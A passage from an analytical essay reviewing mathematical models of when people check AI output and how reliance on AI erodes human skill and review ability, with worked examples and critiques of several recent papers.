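r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

hours on it. The condition is the lawyer's rule in another form, with κ in place of the detection rate and θ in place of the cost of a check. The difference is that θ depends on how busy the team is. More review lengthens the queue, which raises θ and so discourages review. Less review lets more errors through, and some of these return later as repair work and lengthen the queue again. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a value of θ that is consistent with both effects.

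In their numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold for review rises from a risk of 10.6 per cent to one of 32.9 per cent. For a draft that is as likely as not to contain an error, the formulas imply:

| | Ordinary mix of drafts | Riskier mix of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Chance of catching an error | 79% | 34% |

The same draft gets less than a third of the attention because more of the other drafts are risky too. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to a real team, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

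K can include harm to customers, so this reviewer may take everyone's losses into account. If she checks too little, it is only because she has too few hours. More reviewers or fewer drafts would help her, but a bonus would not.

A faster first draft does not always shorten waiting times either. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an average of 0.85 hours of human time with AI assistance and an hour without it. Tasks still wait longer in the AI-assisted queue unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76 per cent of the time, because an occasional error that escapes review takes so long to repair that it delays every task behind it.

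### Cheaper checks and warning flags

Tools can lower the cost of a check, c, for example by linking each clause of a contract to the client's instructions. If such a tool halves the lawyer's cost to $5, she keeps checking until the error rate falls to 0.31 per cent, rather than 0.625 per cent. But if the AI's error rate has already fallen to 0.1 per cent, a check must cost less than $1.60 to be worthwhile. If d and L don't change, checking stays worthwhile in the long run only if c falls at least as fast, in percentage terms, as the error rate.

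The effort needed to produce drafts also matters. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models scientists who have a fixed amount of attention for a growing number of papers. They can ignore, check or trust each paper, and they check rather than trust it when the expected damage from an error outweighs the effort of checking. As AI makes papers easier to write, the number they check stays the same and the share they check falls towards zero. They end up trusting authors with good reputations and ignoring the others. They check papers from a wider range of authors again only if the attention needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. On this account, a firm that uses AI to produce ten times as many drafts would need a tool that makes each check more than ten times quicker.

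Quicker checks also tend to be shallower. Suppose that, instead of the whole draft, the lawyer can read a summary of possible problems, which takes two minutes, costs $2 and catches 30 per cent of errors. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, she would otherwise check nothing, so the summary is worth reading and her clients benefit. At 0.7 per cent, she would otherwise read the whole draft, but the summary gives her a better return on her time, so she catches 30 per cent of errors instead of 80 and her clients are worse off. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that making an AI's advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of the final decision.

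Warning flags don't change c, but they change which contracts the lawyer checks. If 5 of 1,000 contracts are faulty, the average error rate is too low to justify checking. But if the AI marks 50 contracts as uncertain and those include 4 of the faulty ones, the error rate among the marked contracts is 8 per cent, and each check there is worth $128. She reads 50 contracts instead of 1,000 and can expect to catch about 3 of the 5 errors.

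Even a poor flag can get her reading again. If the 50 marked contracts include only one of the 5 faulty ones, their error rate is 2 per cent, which still gives her reason to read them all. But she will miss at least 4 of the 5 errors. The firm would see her reading and correcting contracts, although her review would protect clients from very little. Flags can restore effective oversight only if most of the errors are in the contracts that the AI marks.

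Bastani and Cachon reach a compatible conclusion about pay. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which work to check.

Some experimental evidence supports dividing the work this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied how to combine people and AI in fact-checking. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Almost all the benefit came from this division of labour, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. Their method also accurately predicted the performance of arrangements they had not used to build it.

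The people in that arrangement worked on the uncertain cases and left the confident ones alone, which is efficient when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. But a missing clause may be the kind of error an AI makes with confidence, and if nobody reads the unmarked drafts, the firm has no way to find out. It could find out by having a few of them read at random, but unmarked drafts contain errors so rarely that these checks are not worth the lawyer's own time, so the firm would have to pay for them separately.

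## How reliance and skill drive each other

The rules for when to check an AI's work take the lawyer's skill as given. But the drafts she hands to the AI this year affect how well she can draft next year, which affects how many she hands over then. A model of this loop needs one equation for skill and another for reliance. Researchers studying operators of automated plants were working on the reliance equation by the early 1990s.

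### Trust and self-confidence

Lee studied how operators choose between automatic and manual control in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), a dissertation supervised by Moray, and the two published a paper under the same title in 1994. They found that operators' use of the automation depended on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control, and on how much they had already been using it. Muir and Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) that operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

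Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into equations. Their operator estimates the automation's capability from what she sees of its performance. Her trust then moves part of the way towards that estimate at each step. Leaving out random noise, the rule is

T(n) = (1−s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n)

T is her trust, B is her current estimate and s is the weight she gives to new evidence. Her self-confidence follows the same rule, using an estimate of her own capability. She switches to the automation when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than a threshold, and back to manual control when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by more than that threshold.

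Gao and Lee set s to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.27. Suppose an operator has long rated the automation at 0.9 and herself at 0.5, and then a fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2. Even if she sees this at once, she takes over only at the fifth step, because her trust falls gradually. While the difference between her trust and self-confidence stays below 0.27 in either direction, she keeps using the same mode. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore be using different modes because they started differently.

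Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant, in which faults sometimes affected the automatic control and sometimes the manual control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in how people divided their time between the two. Gao and Lee chose some parameter values to fit the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

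In this model, the operator's capability is an outside input that is lowered by faults but not by lack of practice. This omission hardly matters in a three-day experiment, but it would matter for a lawyer who uses an AI for three years.

### Two equations for one loop

Huang and Vishnoi let the person's capability change with practice. In the symbols used so far, S is skill, u is the share of work handed to the AI, A is the AI's capability and f is the forgetting ratio. Their equations are

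dS/dt = S(1−S) × [(1−u)(1−S) − f·u·S]

du/dt = k·u(1−u) × [(1−S)² − (1−A)²]

The bracketed term in the skill equation is the familiar balance between practice and disuse, and the factor S(1−S) slows any change in skill when S is near 0 or 1.

In the reliance equation, (1−S)² is the average penalty for mistakes in her unaided work, and (1−A)² is the penalty for mistakes in the AI's work. Reliance rises when the AI's penalty is smaller and falls when hers is smaller. The constant k sets how quickly she adjusts. The factor u(1−u) makes reliance change fastest when she hands over half her work, and keeps it at zero for someone who doesn't already use the AI.

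A lawyer with a skill of 0.4 hands over 30 per cent of her drafting to an AI with a capability of 0.5. With f = 2 and k = 3, the values Huang and Vishnoi use for illustration, her reliance rises at a rate of 0.07 per unit of time and her skill at 0.04. Nothing seems wrong yet, because she is still getting better at drafting as she uses the AI more. But as her reliance grows, she soon gets less practice. Her skill stops rising before it reaches 0.5, and from then on it falls.

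### When history decides the outcome

If the firm fixes the share of work, u, that everyone hands over to AI, only the skill equation matters. Skill then settles at (1−u)/(1−u+fu), as in the older practice-and-disuse equation. With f = 2 and a third of the work handed over, novices and experts both end up at 0.5.

If reliance responds to performance, the same person can end up with full skill and no reliance, or with no skill and full reliance. Between these two stable steady states lies a balance point at

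S = A and u = (1−A) / (1−A+fA)

At this point she is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change her reliance, and she practises just enough to keep her skill constant. With A = 0.5 and f = 2, she hands over 33 per cent of her work. The point is a saddle, meaning that the system approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others.

Suppose two lawyers both have a skill of 0.5, the same as their AI. One hands over 25 per cent of her drafts to it and the other 45 per cent. At first neither has a reason to change that share. But the first practises enough to become better than the AI, so she hands over less and practises more. The second slowly gets worse, finds that the AI now does better and hands over more. The first ends with full skill and the second with none. If the firm had fixed their reliance at 25 and 45 per cent, their skills would have ended at 0.60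 and 0.38.

A boundary through the balance point separates the two basins of attraction. Huang and Vishnoi prove that it is a single curve that rises with skill. In this example, with k = 3, it lies at a reliance of roughly 24 per cent for a skill of 0.4, 43 per cent for 0.6 and 62 per cent for 0.8. A novice therefore enters the low-skill basin at a lower reliance than an expert does, but heavy enough reliance puts anyone with less than perfect skill there.

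### Why better AI enlarges the low-skill basin

The balance point gives the exact limit for someone as good as the AI. The table shows this limit for Huang and Vishnoi's forgetting ratio and for the ratio of 0.15 worked out earlier from the meta-analyses of skill decay.

| AI capability | Limit on reliance if f = 2 | Limit on reliance if f = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 63% |
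| 0.9 | 5% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 26% |

For someone less skilled than the AI, the limit is lower still. A lawyer with a skill of 0.5 could start by handing over up to 33 per cent of her work when the AI's capability was 0.5. If the AI's capability is 0.8, with f = 2 and k = 3, her limit falls to about 3 per cent. The better AI outperforms her until her skill reaches 0.8, so she keeps handing over more work throughout the period when she most needs to practise.

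Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never rises when the AI improves. They also prove that any person who starts with some reliance and less than full skill would be in the low-skill basin if the AI were capable enough. The capability required depends heavily on the forgetting ratio, as the table's two columns show, and nobody has measured that ratio in people who work with AI.

A low speed of adjustment, k, is safer for someone who is worse than the AI, because she gets more practice before she hands over much of the work. But if she is better than the AI, adjusting quickly is safer, because she sooner stops using a tool that does worse than she does.

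### How early gains hide later losses

Suppose a lawyer with a skill of 0.5 starts by handing half her work to an AI with a capability of 0.9, while an equally skilled colleague never uses AI. With f = 2 and k = 3, the equations give the following penalties for mistakes, where 0 is perfect work:

| Time | Her skill | Share handed over | Her penalty with the AI | Her colleague's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
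| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 88% | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.13 | nearly 100% | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.06 | nearly 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.03 | nearly 100% | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Until about time 10 her finished work is better than her colleague's, so a firm that looked only at finished work would conclude that the AI was a success. But in a test without the AI at time 5, her penalty would be 0.76, more than twenty times her colleague's.

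Huang and Vishnoi prove that the AI's advantage always ends, at the latest when the colleague who works without it becomes as good as the AI. If she starts with a skill of 0.5, she needs about 10 units of time to catch up with an AI whose skill is 0.9, 21 units if it is 0.95 and 103 if it is 0.99. A firm may therefore see only gains for longer when its AI is better. The units are arbitrary, so they can't be converted into years.

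The proof assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches perfect skill and that the AI always falls short of it. If practice could take a lawyer only to 0.7 and the AI was at 0.8, a lawyer who practised without AI would never catch up with a colleague who relied on it, and reliance would never make the finished work worse. The high-skill state would also disappear, because the AI would outperform everyone and reliance would rise from any starting point above zero. For tasks on which AI already outperforms the best people, the model therefore implies one steady state, with low skill, unless something other than performance limits reliance.

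### What happens when the assumptions change

Huang and Vishnoi tried many variations on the model, and two stable outcomes appeared in all of them. The support for this ranges from proof to simulation:

| Change to the model | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is good at some tasks and bad at others | The same equations, with an average in place of A | Exact derivation |
| The person misjudges the AI | Overrating it enlarges the low-skill basin | Analysis |
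| She learns from the AI's work | Skill in the low state is above zero | Formula for the steady state, and simulation |
| She has several skills | Each can fade at its own rate | Simulation |
| The AI works better for skilled users | Reliance responds less to differences in skill | Simulation |
| The AI improves over time | The moving boundary can overtake people who were safe | Simulation, and analysis that treats the change as gradual |
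| Reliance changes partly at random | Chance matters for people near the boundary | Simulation |

The result for uneven AI holds only if people hand over tasks at random. An AI with a capability of 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.3 on the other half has an average penalty of 0.25, the same as an AI at 0.5 on everything, so the result treats the two as equivalent. But a lawyer who knows that the AI drafts good confidentiality agreements and bad supply contracts will hand over the agreements and keep the contracts. She might then lose her skill at drafting confidentiality agreements while fully preserving her skill at drafting supply contracts.

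If she studies the AI's drafts, the low-skill state rises to βA/(β+f), where β is how strongly she learns from them. With f = 2 and A = 0.8, she ends at 0.27 if β is 1 and at 0.40 if β is 2. Both are well above zero but still below the AI's level, so she has no reason to take work back. In this version, people who are better than the AI also lose skill by studying its drafts, as if they picked up its habits.

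Unused skill need not fall to zero, either. If someone's skill never drops below 0.3, perhaps because of general education, the balance point for A = 0.5 and f = 2 rises from 33 to 56 per cent. People who retain more skill without practice can therefore safely hand over more work to AI.

### How to measure it

Huang and Vishnoi describe how to fit the model to real people. Researchers would record the share of tasks each person hands over to the AI in successive periods, and score the AI alone on comparable tasks. To measure skill, they would randomly assign some tasks for the person to do without AI, since people who choose for themselves may keep the easy ones. They would then estimate f and k from the changes between periods.

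They illustrate the procedure with invented data from four periods of 50 tasks each. Reliance rises from 20 to 38 per cent, skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the AI's capability is 0.8. The estimates are 2.4 for f and 4.6 for k, which put the balance point at a reliance of about 10 per cent. The imaginary person started at 20 per cent, so she was already in the low-skill basin.

A real study would need to set far more tasks or pool many people. In the first period the person does 40 tasks unaided. If each is marked right or wrong, chance alone would typically shift the skill estimate by about 0.07, which is larger than the actual changes of 0.02 to 0.04 between periods.

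Huang and Vishnoi state that evidence would count against their model if it showed that people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary fared no differently later, that early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled, or that a stronger AI did not lower the boundary.

### A model with tipping points

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, reaches a similar result with a different reliance equation. His skill equation has the same two parts, gain from practice and loss from disuse. His reliance equation uses a fixed skill threshold of 0.5 instead of comparing the person with the tool. People use the tool more when it is readily available and when their own skill has fallen below that threshold. They use it less when it is unavailable, and they also drop it at a low constant rate.

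With his parameter values and the tool at 60 per cent of its maximum availability, the equations have three steady states:

| | Skill | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Competent state (stable) | 0.99 | 1% |
| Dividing point (unstable) | 0.67 | 29% |
| Dependent state (stable) | 0.19 | 78% |

If availability rises past 0.87, the competent state disappears and everyone becomes dependent. To regain their skill, people have to reduce availability below 0.38, where the dependent state disappears. A firm that raised availability to 0.9 and then cut it to 0.6 would regain very little skill. Krakauer also calculates that people who haven't learned the skill when they first use the tool become dependent at any availability above about 0.38, while well-trained people stay competent up to about 0.87. He concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding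 agents.

Huang and Vishnoi's model has no such tipping point. Its high-skill state stays stable for every AI capability below 1, and a better AI only shrinks the range of starting points that lead to it. Both models assume that low skill increases reliance and that reliance reduces skill, so their agreement on two stable outcomes is not independent confirmation.

Krakauer adds transparency, the fraction of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct in her own mind, which is high for a map and low for a satellite navigator. In the model, transparency caps the skill that practice can build, and with a sufficiently opaque tool even experts become dependent. But the experts' dependence follows almost directly from how he sets up the cap. It applies even to the steps that people do themselves, and nobody in the simulation can start above it. A lawyer who drafted for ten years before using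 an AI learned from clients and colleagues, so it is hard to see why the AI's opacity should limit what she can do unaided.

Krakauer rates the published evidence for skill decay as strong. He gives the same rating to the evidence that relying on a tool leads people to rely on it more, citing experiments by Storm, Stone and Benjamin in which people who had looked things up online for one task did so more on the next. He finds only moderate, indirect support for the two stable states in his model, from descriptions of pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and so prefer the automation. Nobody has run the direct test he proposes, which is to raise a tool's availability until people's skill collapses, then lower it and see at what level of availability the skill returns.

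### How sharply people respond

Whether there are two stable states depends on how strongly people react to a small change in skill. In Krakauer's model, the temptation to hand over a step falls from 77 to 23 per cent as skill rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If it fell only from 60 to 40 per cent, with everything else unchanged, his equations would have a single steady state at every level of availability and no hysteresis.

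Huang and Vishnoi make a more extreme assumption, that any lasting difference in performance, however small, eventually pushes reliance to zero or 100 per cent. Gao and Lee's operators also tended to use automatic control for all of a trial or none of it, but the probability of using it followed a smoother S-shaped curve across the simulated operators.

That curve can replace the reliance equation if trust equals the AI's capability and self-confidence equals the person's skill. With f = 2, there are then two stable states only when the AI's capability lies between about 0.24 and 0.31. This result is rough, because the curve describes a simulated juice plant, but it suggests that two stable states may be a special case. At a capability of 0.5, there is only one stable state, and everyone would end up handing over about 95 per cent of the work, with a skill of 0.03, whatever their history.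 A period of training would have no lasting effect unless something also changed how they used the AI afterwards.

People must also notice their own decline for it to increase their reliance. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people know how well they would do unaided. Gao and Lee were more careful and let operators see their manual performance only while they were in manual control. A lawyer who drafts only one contract in twenty without AI has little evidence of how good she still is, and may be as overconfident as the Flight Safety Foundation's pilots, which would weaken the loop. But a reviewer who misses more of the AI's errors will overrate the AI, which would strengthen the loop. Huang and Vishnoi's model leaves out this second effect because it treats misjudgement of the AI as constant.

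### Unaided skill is not error detection

In both models, the person either does a task herself or gives it to the AI, and nobody reviews the AI's output before it goes out. S measures how well she would draft a contract, but oversight depends on her detection rate, d.

Drafting skill and the ability to detect errors probably fall together, but they need not fall at the same rate. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study noticed nearly every instrument fault, although many could not diagnose the faults. A lawyer whose drafting skill had dropped to 0.13 might still recognise a badly worded clause but miss an omission. Reading drafts might also preserve her ability to detect errors better than her ability to write, in which case the models would exaggerate the danger to oversight. To apply the models to review, researchers would need to measure how d changes as S falls, separately for visible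 errors and for omissions.

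## Estimates of a critical level of AI capability

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the limit on safe reliance depends on how skilled a person is when she starts using the AI, so there is no single level of AI capability at which skill collapses. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) do propose a single level, at about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full human skill. They calculate that GPT-4 had roughly reached it by March 2023. The title refers to an effect in ecology, where extra food for a prey species can destabilise both the prey and its predators, and a better AI is the equivalent of the extra food.

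### Two equations and a simulated collapse

In the symbols used so far, with g for the rate of learning and λ for the rate of forgetting, the equations are

dS/dt = g(S+ε)(1−S)(1−u) − λuS

du/dt = u(1−u) × [k(A−S) + δū]

The skill equation differs from the older practice-and-disuse equation only in the factor S+ε, which makes learning depend on existing skill, on the reasoning that nobody learns calculus without algebra. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill learn very slowly. A lawyer whose skill has dropped to 0.05 improves at 6 per cent of the speed she would under the older equation.

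In the reliance equation, she hands over more work when the AI is better than she is and when the people around her hand over work too. Their average reliance is ū, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. Park and colleagues set k and δ both to 0.5, so her reliance falls only if her skill exceeds the AI's capability plus ū. If the AI is at 0.8 and her colleagues hand over 30 per cent of their work, she would need a skill above 1.1, which is impossible, so even a perfect drafter in that office would keep handing over more work.

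Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with 50 runs at each of 50 levels of AI capability. The AI failed in 5 per cent of steps, leaving everyone to work unaided.

| AI capability | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The critical level of AI capability was put at 0.85 because average skill fell most steeply around that level. Skill declined less when the AI failed more often. At a capability of 0.90, people's skill ended at 0.13 if the AI never failed and at 0.35 if it failed in a quarter of steps.

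### Why the simulation tips before the equations do

At every AI capability below 1, the equations have two stable states: full skill with no reliance, and no skill with full reliance. Someone with full skill outperforms the AI on her own, so she has no reason to start using it. The full-skill state becomes unstable only when AI capability reaches 1.

Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in the simulation to chance. Each simulated person hands over a task with a probability equal to her reliance, and her skill and reliance also vary slightly at random. An unlucky run can push her across the boundary into the low-skill basin, and her reliance then adds to the pressure on everyone else.

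Chance may well contribute, but the starting point could produce a threshold below 1 without it. Everyone in the simulation starts with a skill of about 0.8 and a reliance of about 10 per cent. With the baseline rates in the paper's supplement (g = 0.05, λ = 0.03) and no randomness at all, the equations give these outcomes:

| Starting skill and reliance | Social pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
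| 0.80 and 10% | Yes | Skill survives an AI at 0.74 but not at 0.75 |
| 0.80 and 10% | No | Skill survives an AI at 0.87 but not at 0.90 |
| 0.95 and 2% | Yes | Skill survives an AI at 0.90 |

These calculations leave out the AI failures and "scope", the share of tasks the AI can do. Park and colleagues set scope at 0.7, but it appears in neither equation. The calculations therefore can't reproduce the figure of 0.85, but they suggest that it reflects a particular population as much as the AI. A profession that started with more skill and less reliance on the same AI would have a higher threshold.

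Park and colleagues call the threshold robust because it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the rates, the social pressure and the scope one at a time. They did not vary the starting point in those tests, although another of their figures shows that the starting point can change the outcome.

The average of 0.59 may also be misleading. In a model with two stable states, some people may be near full skill and others near zero, with hardly anyone near the average.

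### How well the data support the number

To connect the model to real skill loss, Park and colleagues take one reported loss from each of four fields and convert it into a forgetting rate:

λ = −ln(1 − loss) / time

| Field | Loss and period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% in 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% in 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way without satellite navigation | 30% in 36 months | 0.010 per month |
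| Flying | 38% in 240 months | 0.002 per month |

A single loss over a single period always gives exactly one rate, so the model would have fitted any other numbers equally well. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but are still reassured that the same equations suit four fields. The formula leaves out learning and the reliance equation, which are the parts that produce a threshold. Their claim that the rates differ by a factor of about 25 compares a rate per session with a rate per month.

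The estimates of lost skill are themselves unreliable. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of capability, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. Even if that is true, the failure rate can differ greatly from the loss of skill. If the pass mark is 0.80 and every pilot slips from 0.85 to 0.79, all of them fail after losing 7 per cent of their skill. The 30 per cent loss for navigation rests on a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory, and a correlation does not measure how much anyone lost. The pupils were still learning, so their lower marks reflect less learning, not forgetting. Park and colleagues also assume that the Polish endoscopists used AI continuously for three months, but the endoscopists used it in about half of their examinations.

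The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues measure reliance by each country's internet adoption and fit three parameters to 102 scores. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation.

Internet adoption is a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils hand over to machines, and the data end before most pupils could have used AI for it. Many other things changed over those two decades. The average across OECD countries fell by 28 points, 17 of them between the 2018 and 2022 tests, a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues reply that scores were already falling before then, and fell faster where internet use was higher, but they accept that this cannot establish a cause.

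The high percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation is between countries whose scores differed from the start. The equation needs a starting value for each country, presumably its first result, and the count of three parameters leaves out these 15 values. Park and colleagues prefer their model because it scores 521 on a measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), while two rivals that fit the data more closely score 541 and 547. Counting the starting values would raise their model's score to about 590, which is worse than both rivals.

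Even a perfect fit would not support the threshold, because internet adoption is an external input and the test does not measure whether people who lose skill rely more on the technology.

The claim that AI has already crossed the threshold depends on exam results. Park and colleagues divide an AI's score on each of four tests by an expert's score, cap each ratio at 1 and average the four. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57, GPT-4 scores 0.86, the two 2024 models in their table score 0.94 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.96. A less generous estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83, just below the threshold.

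They describe these ratios as upper bounds, since tests may overstate an AI's ability. GPT-4 already has a ratio of 1 on medical licensing questions, and under the equations no doctor can stay skilled at that ratio. Answering exam questions is a small part of a doctor's work, so it would be odd to conclude from this ratio that doctors will lose their skills. But doctors who are still competent don't refute the prediction, because the simulation's steps have no fixed length in months or years and so give no date for the collapse.

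In their discussion, Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the tipping point. This is much more cautious than their abstract, where they call the model validated, but it still overstates the evidence for the decay rates.

### Where other simulations get their decay rates

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how public institutions lose the ability to contest an AI's decisions. In the model, full delegation removes 8 per cent of that ability a year and disuse removes another 9 per cent. At these rates, the ability passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. At other rates, this takes 8 to 50 years.

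Sahoo cites several works on the effect of disuse and says that one of them, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009), shows that complex cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice. That paper concerns memory for words over short periods and argues against the idea that such memories fade mainly because time passes, so it does not support a yearly rate of skill loss. A loss of 10 to 20 per cent a month would also compound to 72 to 93 per cent a year, far more than 9 per cent.

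The form of the equation matters more than the rates. It has no term for rebuilding ability, so an institution can slow its decline but can never regain ability. Sahoo nevertheless reports that institutions recover when they adopt a full set of reforms, including protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, a result the equation cannot produce.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, are more open about their numbers. They simulate 1,000 people with six skills each and choose the decay rates themselves, between 0.002 and 0.004. They use the simulation to try out a set of measures, including the rate at which unaided performance changes, and say that it does not estimate how fast real people lose skill.

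That measure can miss skill loss that has already happened. In the results, people who hand over everything to AI end with very little skill, but their rate of change at the end is almost zero (−0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0039), much the same as for people who never use AI. Similarly, a firm that began testing its lawyers after several years of heavy AI use could find no decline and wrongly conclude that its lawyers had not lost skill.

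### Which assumptions produce a cliff

Whether skill drops abruptly depends partly on how people learn. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to find new ways of working, which people maintain by exploring and experimenting. In the model, practice builds ability in proportion to existing ability raised to a power. If the power is above 1, the model has an abrupt drop even when AI use is fixed. If it is between 0 and 1, recovery is smooth.

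The table applies three learning rules to a lawyer who starts highly skilled and always delegates the same share of her drafting to AI. It uses a forgetting ratio of 0.25, from Battu's illustrations. Under the constant rule, practice closes a fixed fraction of the gap to perfect skill. The second rule multiplies that gain by her current skill, as Park and colleagues do, except for the tiny ε. The third multiplies it by the square of her current skill.

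| Share handed over | Constant rule | Multiplied by skill | Multiplied by skill squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 49% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 51% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the squared rule produces an abrupt collapse in skill. Once the lawyer's skill starts to collapse, cutting her reliance back to 40 per cent restores it only if it is still above 0.21. Multiplying by skill once brings her to zero sooner than the constant rule does, but the decline is continuous and she can reverse it by practising more. The learning rule that Park and colleagues emphasise therefore does not create a tipping point on its own.

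Their tipping point needs reliance that responds to performance. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) shows that this response is enough to produce a tipping point even with the constant rule, in a population whose members copy more successful peers. In this model, unaided work is worth the person's skill, between 0 and 1, and AI-assisted work is worth the same whoever does it. Experts adopt the AI only if its work is worth more than 1, but once everybody relies on it and has lost their skill, its value must fall far below 1 before they return to working unaided.

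How far the AI's value must fall before a population returns to working without it depends on the first people to give it up. They start with almost no skill and must relearn enough to be worth copying before they are tempted back. If people relearn at a fifth of the rate at which they reconsider their choice, the AI's value has to fall below 0.32. If they relearn twice as fast, it only has to fall below 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this threshold, because the first people to give up the AI have almost no skill left to lose. Most attempts at calibration concentrate on forgetting, so they miss the speed of relearning, which determines whether a population can return.

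Social contagion has different effects in the two models. In Lambiotte's model, people copy those who succeed, so a skilled person who works unaided can draw others back to unaided work. In Park and colleagues' equation, social pressure can only raise reliance. Without the equation's comparison between person and AI, this pressure would lead everyone who uses the AI at all to full reliance, with no second stable state. Combined with that comparison, it widens the range of starting conditions that lead to the low-skill state.

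Other assumptions make a cliff less likely. If people change their reliance only slightly when their skill changes, two stable states can merge into one, as they do in Krakauer's model. Lambiotte also includes crowding, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work with the same tools, which limits adoption.

### Recovery after the AI is withdrawn

Whether skill recovers is a better test for a critical level of AI capability than how suddenly average skill declines. The average could decline smoothly even if each person's skill drops abruptly at a critical level, because people might reach that point at different times. A sudden drop in the average could also occur without a critical level, since a whole firm may switch to a better AI on the same day.

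Park and colleagues' skill equation conflicts with their claims that people below the boundary would stay there even if the AI disappeared, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Without AI, the equation has no forgetting term, so skill always rises. Their supplement gives about 2,000 steps to get from zero skill to 0.5, but solving the equation exactly gives 92. The larger figure seems to leave out the way learning speeds up as skill returns, and they report a recovery time of 78 steps in their own sensitivity analysis.

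The learning rules still predict different recoveries. Suppose the lawyer hands over everything for 100 steps, which reduces her skill from 1 to 0.05 at their forgetting rate, and then works entirely without AI, with g = 0.05:

| Skill regained | Constant rule | Multiplied by skill | Multiplied by skill squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 steps | 28 steps | 331 steps |
| 0.5 | 13 steps | 55 steps | 419 steps |
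| 0.9 | 45 steps | 98 steps | 481 steps |

Under Park and colleagues' rule, she needs about as long to recover as she took to decline. The early tests distinguish best between the rules, so researchers would have to test people every week from the day the AI is withdrawn.

None of these rules accounts for the fact that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which should help individuals recover quickly at first. Battu's reasons for a slow start apply better to organisations, which need mentors, working routines and institutional memory to rebuild an ability. For example, a lawyer might regain her drafting skill within weeks, while a firm that has lost all its experienced drafters might struggle for years.

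A recovery curve tests only the learning rule. To test whether there are two stable states, researchers would have to return the AI after a period of unaided work. They could randomly assign people to a short or long period without it, then let everyone choose how much to use it. If there is one steady state, both groups will drift back to the same skill and reliance. If there are two, those who practised long enough to cross the boundary between them will stay skilled.

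Researchers would need to follow each person separately, because averages can mislead here too. Lambiotte finds that two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can end up in opposite states, depending on how skill is divided between users and non-users.

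## When review turns into a formality

Huang and Vishnoi's model leaves out review, and review adds another feedback loop. A lawyer who stops reading drafts may lose the ability to find errors in them, which makes reading them even less worth her time.

### A tipping point in checking

The following illustration combines a standard rule for when a check is worth the effort with a standard model of how people lose skill through disuse. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the combination on people.

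As before, reading a draft costs the lawyer $10 and a missed error costs her $2,000, so she reads when e × d × L exceeds c. But her detection rate, d, now depends on what she does. It stays at 0.8 while she reads the drafts and gradually sinks to 0.2 after she stops. A lawyer in practice stops reading when the AI's error rate falls below

10 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 0.625 per cent

Once her detection rate has sunk to 0.2, she starts again only when the error rate rises above

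10 / (0.2 × 2,000) = 2.5 per cent

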